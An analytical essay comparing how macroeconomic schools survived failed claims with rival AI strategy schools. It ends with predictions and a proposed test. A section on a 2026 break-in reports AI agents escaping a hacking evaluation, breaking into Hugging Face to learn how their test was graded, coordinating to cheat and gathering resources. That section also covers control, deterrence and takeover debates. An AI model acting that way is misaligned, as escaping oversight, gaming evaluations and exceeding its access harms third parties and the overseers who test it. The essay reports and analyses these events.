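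Values could also affect the research itself. In *Political Language in Economics*, Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2022) gathered about 80,000 articles and working papers, and used campaign donations and signed petitions to identify 2,471 of the economists who wrote them as left- or right-leaning. They then trained a program to predict these leanings from the phrases the economists used. Given one left-leaning and one right-leaning economist it had not seen before, the program identified which was which about 70 percent of the time. When they used it to predict the leanings of the remaining economists, macroeconomists came out more conservative than average.

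Jelveh and colleagues found that the predicted politics of researchers matched their published estimates. One example is the elasticity of taxable income, the percentage by which people's reported income rises when the share they keep after tax rises by 1 percent. A standard formula uses it to find the best tax rate on the highest incomes:

best top rate = 1 / (1 + 1.5 × elasticity)

The expected elasticity rises from about 0.13 for the most left-leaning researcher in this literature to 0.48 for the most right-leaning, which lowers the best tax rate from 84 to 58 percent. Jelveh and colleagues do not claim that politics causes the difference, because an economist who finds that taxes do great harm may become conservative as a result. When they used only authors whose donations or petitions they had observed, they had just 31 estimates, and the link was no longer statistically significant.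 Most of the estimates come from labor economics, and none is a fiscal multiplier.

Gordon and Dahl, by contrast, found broad agreement and no sign of separate camps among the economists on their panel. Only 6 percent of the panel's answers contradicted the majority, and on 32 of the 80 statements there was no contradiction at all. Two panelists who had worked in Washington for different parties were no more likely to disagree than any other pair.

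Gordon and Dahl defined agreement generously, though. One statement said that the Fed's new policies of 2011 would raise growth in 2012 by at least one percentage point. On the panel, 54 percent disagreed and 41 percent were uncertain, which they counted as consensus because nobody agreed. When they required identical answers, 30 percent of responses differed from the most common one. Bet On It's *An Amazing Consensus among Economists* objects that the organizers chose the panel's 41 members, and cites a wider survey in which economists who vote Democratic often differ from those who vote Republican. Jelveh and colleagues also predicted panel members' politics, and found that the predictions matched the members' answers to questions about how well markets work.

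The two sets of findings can be reconciled, because the statement about the Fed called for a prediction, while Fuchs and colleagues asked which policies economists favor. People who roughly agree about a policy's effects can still disagree about whether to adopt it. Macroeconomists' politics also don't predict some of their most important positions. Summers, who had served under two Democratic presidents, gave the best-known warning against a third one's spending plan in 2021.

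### Training and careers

In 1976 Robert Hall named the two sides in macroeconomics after the water near their universities. The freshwater economists taught near the Great Lakes, at Chicago, Minnesota, Rochester and elsewhere, and included most of the new classical school. The saltwater economists taught at coastal universities such as Harvard, MIT and Berkeley, and most of them favored some version of Keynesian economics.

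Önder and Terviö (2015), in *Is Economics a House Divided?*, tested whether the division shows up in what economists cite. They considered every way of splitting the top departments into two equal groups and chose the split with the fewest citations between the groups from 1990 to 2010. Citations divided much more sharply than chance would explain, and the groups matched the freshwater and saltwater labels throughout the period. Dawn (2015) reports that the split was sharpest in macroeconomics.

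Group membership has a small average effect on which papers economists cite. Marginal Revolution's *Is economics a house divided?* (2016) quotes the finding that economists were about 16 percent more likely to cite a paper from another university in their own group than one from the other group. If both groups produced equally many papers, an economist who cited 100 of them would choose about 54 from her own group and 46 from the other. People also cite work they have heard at seminars or that deals with their own topic, so a difference of this size need not reflect belief.

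Citations affect careers, and D'Ippoliti found that economists receive more of them from authors who are close to them politically. In *Romer v. Lucas*, published on Uneasy Money, David Glasner says he thinks careers mattered most in the spread of Lucas's program. He sees nothing wrong with scientists clinging to a theory against the evidence, as Galileo did, provided their rivals can make themselves heard. In his view, Lucas's new techniques gave young economists such good chances to advance that many natural opponents joined him.

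Training may also affect policymakers. Michael Bordo and Klodiana Istrefi used newspaper reports to classify members of the Fed's rate-setting committee from the 1960s to 2015. They found that about 70 percent had a lasting reputation as hawks, who worry most about inflation, or doves, who worry most about jobs. Members who studied at universities associated with the Chicago school were more likely to be hawks. So were members born in times of high inflation, which suggests that education was only one influence. Students may also choose a university because they already share its outlook.

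Other evidence suggests that the influence of training fades or was weak from the start. Gordon and Dahl found that panel members with doctorates from the same university agreed with each other no more often than other members did. Romer, who studied at both MIT and Chicago, recalls that rational expectations took over MIT's doctoral program very quickly, although Robert Solow, MIT's best-known macroeconomist, was hostile to Lucas's work. A school can also decline because its members struggle to find jobs. Chatelain and Ralf suggest that real-business-cycle theory suffered because central banks are major employers of macroeconomists and could not go on hiring people whose models gave central banks no role.

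### Four claims that lost ground

If scarce evidence fully explained why the schools survived, economists would give up a claim about as fast as evidence against it built up. The table lists four claims that lost most of their support. The dates are rough because members of a school rarely give up a claim at the same time, and some never do.

| Claim | Contrary event | Holders' response | Time to retreat |
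|---|---|---|---|
| A stable trade-off between inflation and unemployment (Keynesian) | Inflation stayed high as unemployment rose from 1970 | Cited special factors, raised the normal rate of unemployment, then dropped the long-run trade-off | About 8 years |
| Steady money growth as the rule for policy (monetarist) | The velocity of M1 left its trend in the early 1980s | Blamed new kinds of bank account and turned to other measures of money | 10 to 20 years |
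| Expected monetary policy cannot affect output (new classical) | Deep recessions followed the Fed's announced disinflation, and tests rejected the claim | Said that people had not believed the Fed, or moved to a theory without money | About 5 years |
| Money has almost no effect on output (real-business-cycle) | The same recessions | Blamed other shocks, or limited the theory to periods of good monetary policy | About 15 years |

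The Keynesian retreat fits the idea that opinion followed the evidence. New evidence arrived every year in the 1970s, and most Keynesians had changed their equations before the decade ended. The claims in the last two rows of the table do not fit this idea, because the same recessions counted against both, yet one lasted about three times as long as the other.

New classical economists who gave up the claim about expected policy could move to Kydland and Prescott's model without changing their methods or their advice. Real-business-cycle theorists who accepted that money matters also had to accept sticky prices, which gave them a reason to support active policy. This shift became easier in the 1990s, when New Keynesians offered models built with real-business-cycle methods. Monetarists also retreated faster once the Taylor rule of 1993 gave supporters of predictable policy a rule that did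 not depend on velocity.

This pattern supports the explanation based on training and careers more than the others, because economists gave up a claim faster when they could keep the skills they had spent years acquiring. But a sensible scientist might also behave this way, since a flawed theory can be more useful than none.

Summers's argument also gets some support. Each retreat began after an event visible in the published figures, and formal tests played a clear part only in the third row. But a visible event was not enough by itself, or the real-business-cycle claim would have been abandoned by the mid-1980s.

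The evidence that schools survived through deference to their leaders is mixed. The quick retreat in the third row came when Lucas turned to Prescott's theory and many of his followers went with him, as Romer would expect. But monetarists lost most of their support while Milton Friedman was still alive and famous.

The table does not show that political values decided which claims economists dropped, because the Keynesians and the monetarists both lost claims that had supported their preferred policies. Values may better explain the policy views they kept. After 1978 Keynesians still wanted governments to fight recessions, monetarists who gave up money targets still wanted the central bank to follow a rule, and the new classical economists opposed fine-tuning under both of their theories. Only the fourth retreat required a school to change its main advice, which may be another reason it was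 so slow.

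## Rival schools of AI strategy and the tests they have faced

An AI strategy school is a group that shares a view of where AI is heading and what governments, companies and researchers should do about it. Four schools set out their cases in 2025 and 2026. They disagree mainly about whether companies can safely build superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task), whether governments should let them try, and how fast it would change the world.

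### Build at the frontier, but more slowly

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes to build the most capable AI systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on what builders and governments do, rather than being fixed. Whether criminals can use a model for a cyberattack depends on its safeguards. Whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices would make the risks very small.

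Amodei also argues that a leading company that behaves responsibly attracts talented people, and that its rivals copy its practices to keep up. He calls this the Race to the Top. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and he reports that those companies then take much more interest in that practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that a recruit who wants to fit in will name whatever Anthropic is proud of. He also objects that a leading company speeds up the race to superintelligence, and Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field. Amodei claims that Anthropic makes AI less risky than it would be if the company didn't exist, which can't be tested directly because nobody can observe the industry without Anthropic.

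Amodei saw little use in the 2023 calls for a pause because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world. He compares studying their dangers to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for now wanting to slow down. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build the next generation of AI, and which he says has made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The other is the break-in at Hugging Face in July. He wants outside evaluators working inside every frontier company, an agreement among democratic countries to limit the pace of progress, and an attempt to coordinate with China. He still rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from AI, and believes it can be built safely. The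 Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones.

### Halt by international agreement

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education program at the University of Texas).

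Developers adjust billions of numbers until a model behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals directly. Yudkowsky and Soares think this process leaves the model with drives that match the developers' wishes only in conditions like those of training. They compare it with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy. People later invented sweeteners that supply none. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence with such drives to take resources that people need to live, and they think people could not stop it. Engineers usually learn from failures, but in their view the engineers would not survive the first serious failure here. They therefore want a treaty that gathers powerful AI chips into monitored sites and stops research toward superintelligence, with governments ready to destroy data centers run in violation of it.

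The conclusion is older than the models that people now cite for and against it. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recalls an April 2022 post in which Yudkowsky declared it obvious that humanity would not solve the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI's aims match people's. The central prediction can't be proved wrong until superintelligence exists, as critics complain, but the step about training can be tested on present models, and evidence against it would weaken the whole argument.

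Some people want a halt for less absolute reasons. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. That is far longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks an international deal is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. He and Amodei disagree largely about how much time is needed. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland doubts that researchers are that close to knowing how to align a superintelligence. Neither has a way to measure how much alignment research is enough.

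### Deterrence between states

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They assume that a state with a monopoly on superintelligence could dominate all others, and that its rivals know this and would therefore sabotage any project that came close. The rivals would start with spying and covert interference, escalating if necessary to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centers. Each government expects this and so holds back. Hendrycks and his coauthors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the major powers. They also want to keep advanced chips and models away from terrorists and to build up domestic chip production.

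Deterrence fails if a government cannot see in time what its rival is doing. A nuclear test is hard to hide, but a research team may make a large advance in its algorithms with no visible change outside the building. The danger is greatest in what Hendrycks and his coauthors call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, because a rival might have only months to notice and act.

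The theory is also hard to test, because only a bid for dominance would provide clear evidence, and the policy is meant to prevent such bids. If no state makes one, the threat of sabotage may have worked, or no state may have been able or willing to try anyway.

### Gradual change and resilience

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor opposed the other schools' picture of the future in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By their definition, a normal technology can still transform society, as electricity and the internet did. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, whether the forecast is utopia or extinction.

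They argue that people and organizations set the pace of change. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of medicine, where AI may find candidate drugs much faster but clinical trials still take years. If discovery takes four years and trials take seven, AI that made discovery instant would cut the wait for a new drug from eleven years to seven. Further progress in discovery would not shorten the wait, so reformers should focus on speeding up the trials.

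Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI capabilities will keep improving quickly, and they expect highly capable models to be widely available. They therefore center their advice on resilience, a society's ability to withstand misuse and accidents, and treat alignment as one defense among several. They think many AI executives and the industry's strongest critics make the same mistake of assuming that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle in society. They also criticize people who defend existing institutions for their own sake, and give resistance to self-driving cars as an example.

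### Forecasters against one another

The Forecasting Research Institute has made the most careful attempts to test such disagreements. In 2023 it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were skeptical, and it published the results in March 2024. The worried participants were all specialists, and most of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Both groups studied and debated each other's arguments, then estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

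The worriers' median fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Moving a skeptic from 0.12 to 20 percent would take evidence about 200 times as likely if the worriers are right as if they are wrong. Eight independent observations, each twice as likely if the worriers are right, would be just enough.

The institute also asked which questions that would be answered by 2030 would do most to bring the groups' views together. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics would become more worried if the evaluator found this, and the worriers less worried if it did not. By the participants' own estimates, allowing for how likely each answer was, a question of this kind would close only about one point of the 20-point gap.

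The groups' forecasts were much closer for the next thousand years. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the worriers 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time. So they disagreed less about whether AI could do great harm than about how soon, and perhaps about what people would do in the meantime. The institute concluded that different long-run expectations explained most of the gap and misunderstanding explained little. However, its sample was small, and it had picked people because they disagreed.

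The institute was able to score predictions from a larger exercise, a 2022 tournament for 169 people. Of these, 89 were superforecasters and most of the rest were experts on particular risks. The experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38 percent. By 2025, the answers to several dozen of the short-term questions were known. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual result on four AI tests.

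| Test | Superforecasters (percent) | Experts (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |
| Average | 9.7 | 24.6 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so more. The four results would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters' if they were independent, but all four reflect the same surprise, the speed of progress after 2022. Across all the scored questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the institute found no clear relation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. Short-term accuracy was therefore little help in deciding whose forecast for 2100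 to believe. A skeptic can accept that models pass exams sooner than she expected and still think that institutions will keep them under control.

Kapoor and colleagues are testing a claim closer to the schools' disagreement, that AI will soon automate AI research. In a 2026 trial, part of a project called CRUX, they had frontier agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, attempt open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between tasks with easily checked answers, on which AI improves quickly, and long, messy ones.

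The result doesn't contradict Amodei's statement that AI is already speeding up its own development. Agents that write and test code can save human researchers much time without being able to choose a good research question. The two accounts differ about what comes next, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the trial regularly with better models. If the papers remain poor while companies' progress keeps accelerating, the trial will have measured something less important than Kapoor and colleagues thought.

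### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn how the test was graded. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the immediate consequences were limited, but that similar behavior inside a hospital or a power grid could have done far more damage.

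In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI explains that it first treated the break-in mainly as a security issue because the agents had compromised another company's platform. It later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not want, to solve hard tasks.

Amodei stressed the agents' aims. He wrote in September that they had behaved as a "fanatically devoted collective," sacrificing themselves for the group. He did not treat the incident as one company's failure, because milder ones had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He thought a more capable swarm with the same aims could have caused a catastrophe, and that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet. The forecast has a date but concerns only what a swarm could do, so if no swarm takes over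 the internet by September 2027, Amodei can say that none tried or that better safeguards prevented it.

Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, treat the incident as part of a longer sequence. They write that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, followed by large waves of activity on the internet in June and the attacks on other companies in July. They describe agents that coordinated to cheat, gathered resources and investigated their own mortality. They stress that outsiders learned only in August that things had been much worse than OpenAI's first announcements implied. This account fits their view that companies don't control the AIs they grow, though agents clumsy enough for investigators to reconstruct their actions are very far from the superintelligence in the book.

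Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, cite the agents' clumsiness as evidence for their view. They think AI develops continuously, so dangerous behavior appears while it is still fairly harmless, and they note that the agents were caught while "incompetent at hiding their traces." They call the break-in primarily a security problem because known control methods would have prevented it. They would therefore put additional money into controlling agents before alignment, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still testing a model, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as hacking.

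The attack challenged Hendrycks's school the least, because it was not an attack by one state on another. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, connect it with intelligence recursion and with calls for companies to slow down together. An advocate of deterrence could add that governments now have more reason to fear a rival's laboratory. But it is not clear how the threat of sabotage could prevent an accident, since a government does not choose to have one.

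The security and alignment readings are compatible. The agents needed both a reason to break in and a way to do it, so either better controls or better-behaved models would have prevented the attack. Asking which was the real cause therefore can't decide between the schools. It would be more informative if agents escaped from a company that had carefully applied the known controls. That would count against Kapoor and Narayanan's cautious optimism that control can keep pace with capability if companies and governments invest enough. The break-in also partly matches the question that the Forecasting Research Institute's participants had singled out, because the agents acquired resources, but that was only part of the question.

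### Small gains or explosive growth

Economists have a parallel dispute about how much AI will raise output. Daron Acemoglu of MIT made the best-known low estimate in 2024. He measured total factor productivity, the quantity that economists calculate as the Solow residual, using a simple relation:

productivity gain = share of work AI takes over × average saving in cost

Earlier studies suggested that AI could affect 19.9 percent of work and that using it would be profitable for 23 percent of that work, or 4.6 percent of all work. Two experiments, with writers and customer service staff, implied savings of about 27 percent of labor costs, or 14.4 percent of total costs. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percent a year.

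Acemoglu's estimate depends on its inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published figures into the same formula in 2024 and got gains of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. Acemoglu's 23 percent came from a study of computer vision and his savings figure came from early chatbots, so both numbers could be too low for later systems. His method also counts only savings on work people already do, which leaves out new products and faster scientific research.

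Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued in 2023 that AI able to replace most human labor could plausibly push growth above 30 percent a year. At that rate output doubles in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3 percent. Today a richer economy can build more machines but can't quickly produce more workers. If AI can do the workers' jobs, extra output pays for more AI labor, which raises output further.

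The disagreement is about whether automated work can substitute for the work that AI cannot do. Suppose AI speeds up half of all work. In the middle column of the table, every product needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, just as a drug needs both discovery and trials. In the last column, people can substitute one kind for the other fairly easily, and output rises with the square root of the speedup.

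| Speedup of the automated half | Output, no substitution (times the original) | Output, easy substitution (times the original) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 32 |

Without substitution, output can never more than double, however good AI becomes. This arithmetic underlies the claim that institutions and other bottlenecks set the pace. Erdil and Besiroglu can reply that the part AI cannot do will shrink toward zero, which the table does not rule out.

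Official figures show no explosion in growth so far. Output per hour in American business grew by about 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019 and by roughly 2 percent a year after that, but the improvement began before most firms used generative AI. Faster growth in total output would not by itself show that AI was useful, because building data centers adds to output whether or not the models inside ever make anyone more productive. The figures may also understate AI's effect. Measured productivity can dip before it rises, because the statistics include the hours firms spend reorganizing their work around a new technology but don't count the reorganization as output.

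These data cannot yet show which of the modest forecasts is right. If productivity growth varies by about 1.5 percentage points from year to year, distinguishing an AI effect of 0.07 points from one of 0.68 would take roughly 25 years, even if economists knew exactly what growth would have been without AI. Statisticians also commonly revise their estimates of quarterly growth by about half a point, several times the yearly effect that Acemoglu forecasts. Growth of 30 percent would be visible within a year, but Erdil and Besiroglu's forecast applies only once AI can replace most workers, so ordinary growth before then does not refute it.

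## What the macroeconomic record predicts for AI strategy

The history of macroeconomics suggests six predictions about the AI strategy schools. They are inferences from a single field, so each should be paired with a result that would count against it.

### Forecasts, side assumptions and policy

AI strategy schools will probably survive failed forecasts by changing side assumptions, as Keynesians did when they raised the normal rate of unemployment and monetarists did when they changed their measure of money. The AI Futures Project is an early example. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen described a future in which AI takes over its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. They made their predictions concrete so that people could "evaluate years later who was right." In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found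 that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent.

Part of the group's forecasting relied on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a person. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut the horizon he thought necessary for fully automated coding from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) conceded that the method had "huge weaknesses" and added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on AI companies' revenue.

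The group kept its central claim throughout: automated AI research will lead quickly to superintelligence. To its credit, it published its reasons for each change, and its forecasts have moved both later and earlier. The fastest of the four retreats in macroeconomics took about five years. If a leading AI school gave up its main policy advice within a year or two of a failed forecast, the prediction drawn from macroeconomics would be wrong.

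Accurate forecasts of AI progress will not by themselves show which policy works. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is evidence against advice that assumes AI models will improve slowly. But Amodei, Lifland and Yudkowsky all expect rapid progress, and they recommend a slower race, an early pause and an enforced worldwide halt, respectively. Even a government that knew when superintelligence would arrive would not know which of these policies would reduce the risk.

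People can also be wrong about the next few years without changing their view of the longer run. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, Ege Erdil, who has forecast explosive growth, says he was too pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics. He had also thought that leading AI companies might earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year in ten years, and now expects them to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. Forecasting scores would matter more than macroeconomic history suggests if the most accurate forecasters came to favor one policy and the rest adopted it because of those forecasters' record.

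### Safeguards that work

If safeguards succeed, people will see little harm, and many will conclude that the safeguards were unnecessary. A central bank that offsets every disturbance makes its policy look unnecessary in the same way. Suppose the companies with the most dangerous models would have ten serious incidents a year without safeguards, and their safeguards prevent eight. Companies with safer models use no safeguards and have two incidents. Both groups then have two incidents a year, so anyone who compares them may decide that safeguards do nothing.

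After two decades of mild recessions, Lucas declared the problem of preventing depressions solved, and most modelers left banks out of their models. A quiet decade in AI could similarly lead companies and governments to cut back on safeguards, particularly since people would also see no disasters if the danger had never existed. This prediction would be wrong if spending on safeguards, and legal requirements for them, held steady through about five years without a serious incident. Companies could help keep safeguards in place by publishing how many dangerous actions the safeguards block, and by showing what a sealed-off copy of the model does without them.

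### What changes minds

Large surprises will move opinion more than formal analysis will, and every school will claim them as evidence for its views. *The artificial macroeconomist*, by Scott Sumner, quotes Milton Friedman's 1975 remark crediting the rediscovery of money to "double-digit inflation and double-digit interest rates" rather than to theory or statistics. Several people have already cited the break-in at Hugging Face as support for their views, including one outside the four schools. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026), a lawyer who represents plaintiffs suing AI companies over copyright, wrote that the year's events were in some sense bearing out his 2024 forecast that a failure of alignment was a much likelier cause of catastrophe than an AI with malign intentions.

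The best counterexample so far is a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) summarizes METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised METR, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November. They moved their forecasts much earlier, and according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, many others did too.

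METR's estimate worked more like a shocking inflation figure than a formal test of rival theories. It doesn't seem to have moved people between schools. The day Lifland and colleagues published their new forecast, Kapoor and colleagues restated their view that human and organizational change sets the pace. If a formal study led prominent members of one school to join another without any startling event or number, that would count against the prediction.

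### Shared methods and official doctrine

The schools will agree on methods before they agree on causes, as macroeconomists did when they adopted one kind of model but kept disputing what causes recessions. In July 2025 Larsen, of the *AI 2027* group, and Kapoor spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term questions on which the two sides strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they wrote for Asterisk with Narayanan, Kokotajlo and Lifland, lists what all five agreed on. They agreed that AI would soon match experts on most existing benchmarks, that nobody had solved alignment, and that independent auditors should evaluate frontier models regularly. They still disagreed about what limits progress. The *AI 2027* group expects automated research to bring rapid gains, while Narayanan and Kapoor think the most capable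 systems will have to learn from real-world use, which takes time.

Evaluators are also working toward common standards. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), from the CRUX project, recommends six practices for trials of long, realistic tasks, including publishing the logs, reporting costs and recording every human intervention. Common standards make disputes easier to conduct, but they can leave out something important, as macroeconomists' shared method did with banks. The order of agreement would be reversed if the schools agreed on what limits AI progress before they agreed on how to measure it.

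Governments will also revive AI doctrines by appointing people who hold them. Most economists had long abandoned money as a guide to policy when Warsh brought it back into the Fed's official language. The inflation after the pandemic helped his case, but the change came with his appointment. AI offices are new and small, so one adviser could have more influence over them. This is the weakest of the six predictions, because it rests largely on one example, and Warsh has not set a money target. The prediction would fail if, over the next decade, governments mostly changed their AI strategies in response to published findings while the same officials stayed in place.

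### Where the comparison fails

Some AI disputes should be shorter than those in macroeconomics, because a developer can run the same model a thousand times with and without a safeguard, while economists can't rerun the 2008 financial crisis. Forecasts of what AI will add to annual economic growth range from 0.1 to 30 percent, but AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) traces the range to three assumptions whose predictions economists can already test.

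AI also changes faster than economies do. At the rate recessions occur, it could take about 46 years to turn a firm opponent of a theory into an equally firm supporter. If AI produces an equally informative episode every six months, the same change of mind would take three and a half years. But rapid change makes evidence obsolete. Acemoglu based his estimate of cost savings on early chatbots, and within months critics will be able to call any trial of today's agents outdated too.

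Other features of AI should make disputes about it last longer. Recessions recur, so economists who misjudge one can do better in the next. People may not survive the catastrophe that Yudkowsky and Soares predict, and near misses will not settle whether the catastrophe would have happened. AI also has no equivalent of the GDP series, which has measured roughly the same thing since 1947.

A few companies hold much of the best evidence on AI. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help its competitors. Much of what METR saw was also open to several interpretations. Donald Hester could recalculate Friedman and Meiselman's correlations in 1964 because the figures were public, but nobody outside Anthropic and METR can do the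 same with the redacted evidence. AI companies and a few donors also fund much of the research on AI safety, so researchers whose conclusions displease them may find it harder to get work.

Better analysis, including analysis by AI, can't remove all of these obstacles. Sumner imagines asking a superintelligence for the size of the fiscal multiplier. The answer would depend on what the central bank was doing, and it would be zero if the bank was keeping total spending stable. Whether a pause makes AI safer also depends on what other companies and countries do in the meantime.

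### Are these really schools?

A skeptic could object that AI strategy is too young to have schools like those in macroeconomics. Monetarists and Keynesians had textbooks, doctoral programs and decades of rival estimates. Hendrycks's case for deterrence dates from March 2025, and Amodei went from rejecting a slowdown to proposing one in about three years. If Larsen and Kapoor couldn't find a strong near-term disagreement in two days, their schools may just be groups of people with different guesses about dates.

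The objection is partly right. Economists were slowest to abandon a claim when doing so meant losing skills they had spent years acquiring, and few AI strategists have spent that long learning a method, so they may change their minds faster than economists did. This weakens the prediction about side assumptions more than the others. But the groups do have distinct accounts of what drives AI progress, and they give governments incompatible advice. The prediction about safeguards doesn't depend on schools, since it requires only that people judge a policy by the harm they see.

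### A test between two schools

Lifland and colleagues now make a claim specific enough to test against the views of Narayanan and Kapoor. They forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down substantially. By their definition, AI reaches this level roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Companies are unlikely to reveal that preference by firing all their human researchers, so a test needs another measure.

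Anthropic's own threshold is an obvious candidate measure. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that Anthropic will consider AI research dramatically accelerated when its progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks METR's report shows that it already has. Because they disagree and outsiders can't see the evidence, this measure would probably prolong the dispute.

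A better one comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a trial that gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and $3,000 to pay for the use of an AI model. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' results 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, but they stuck with unpromising approaches and left more than half the money unspent. Two papers is a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were grading and may have preferred their own approach.

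A larger version could use 20 unpublished papers, with agents finishing their attempts by December 31, 2027. For each question, outside experts would choose the better of the agents' paper and the original, without knowing which was which. Each pair would need several experts because reviewers can disagree. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions.

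If the agents were as good as the original authors, experts would prefer the agents' papers about ten times out of 20, and the chance of their preferring five or fewer would be 2 percent. If the agents could match the authors only one time in ten, the chance of experts preferring ten or more of the agents' papers would be below one in 100,000. The table lists hypothetical forecasts that the two schools might make before the test and shows how an observer who began with even odds should revise those odds after seeing the result.

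| Agents' papers preferred, out of 20 | AI Futures Project's forecast (percent) | Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast (percent) | Observer's resulting confidence in the AI Futures Project (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 60 | 5 | 92 |
| 6 to 9 | 15 | 15 | 50 |
| 5 or fewer | 25 | 80 | 24 |

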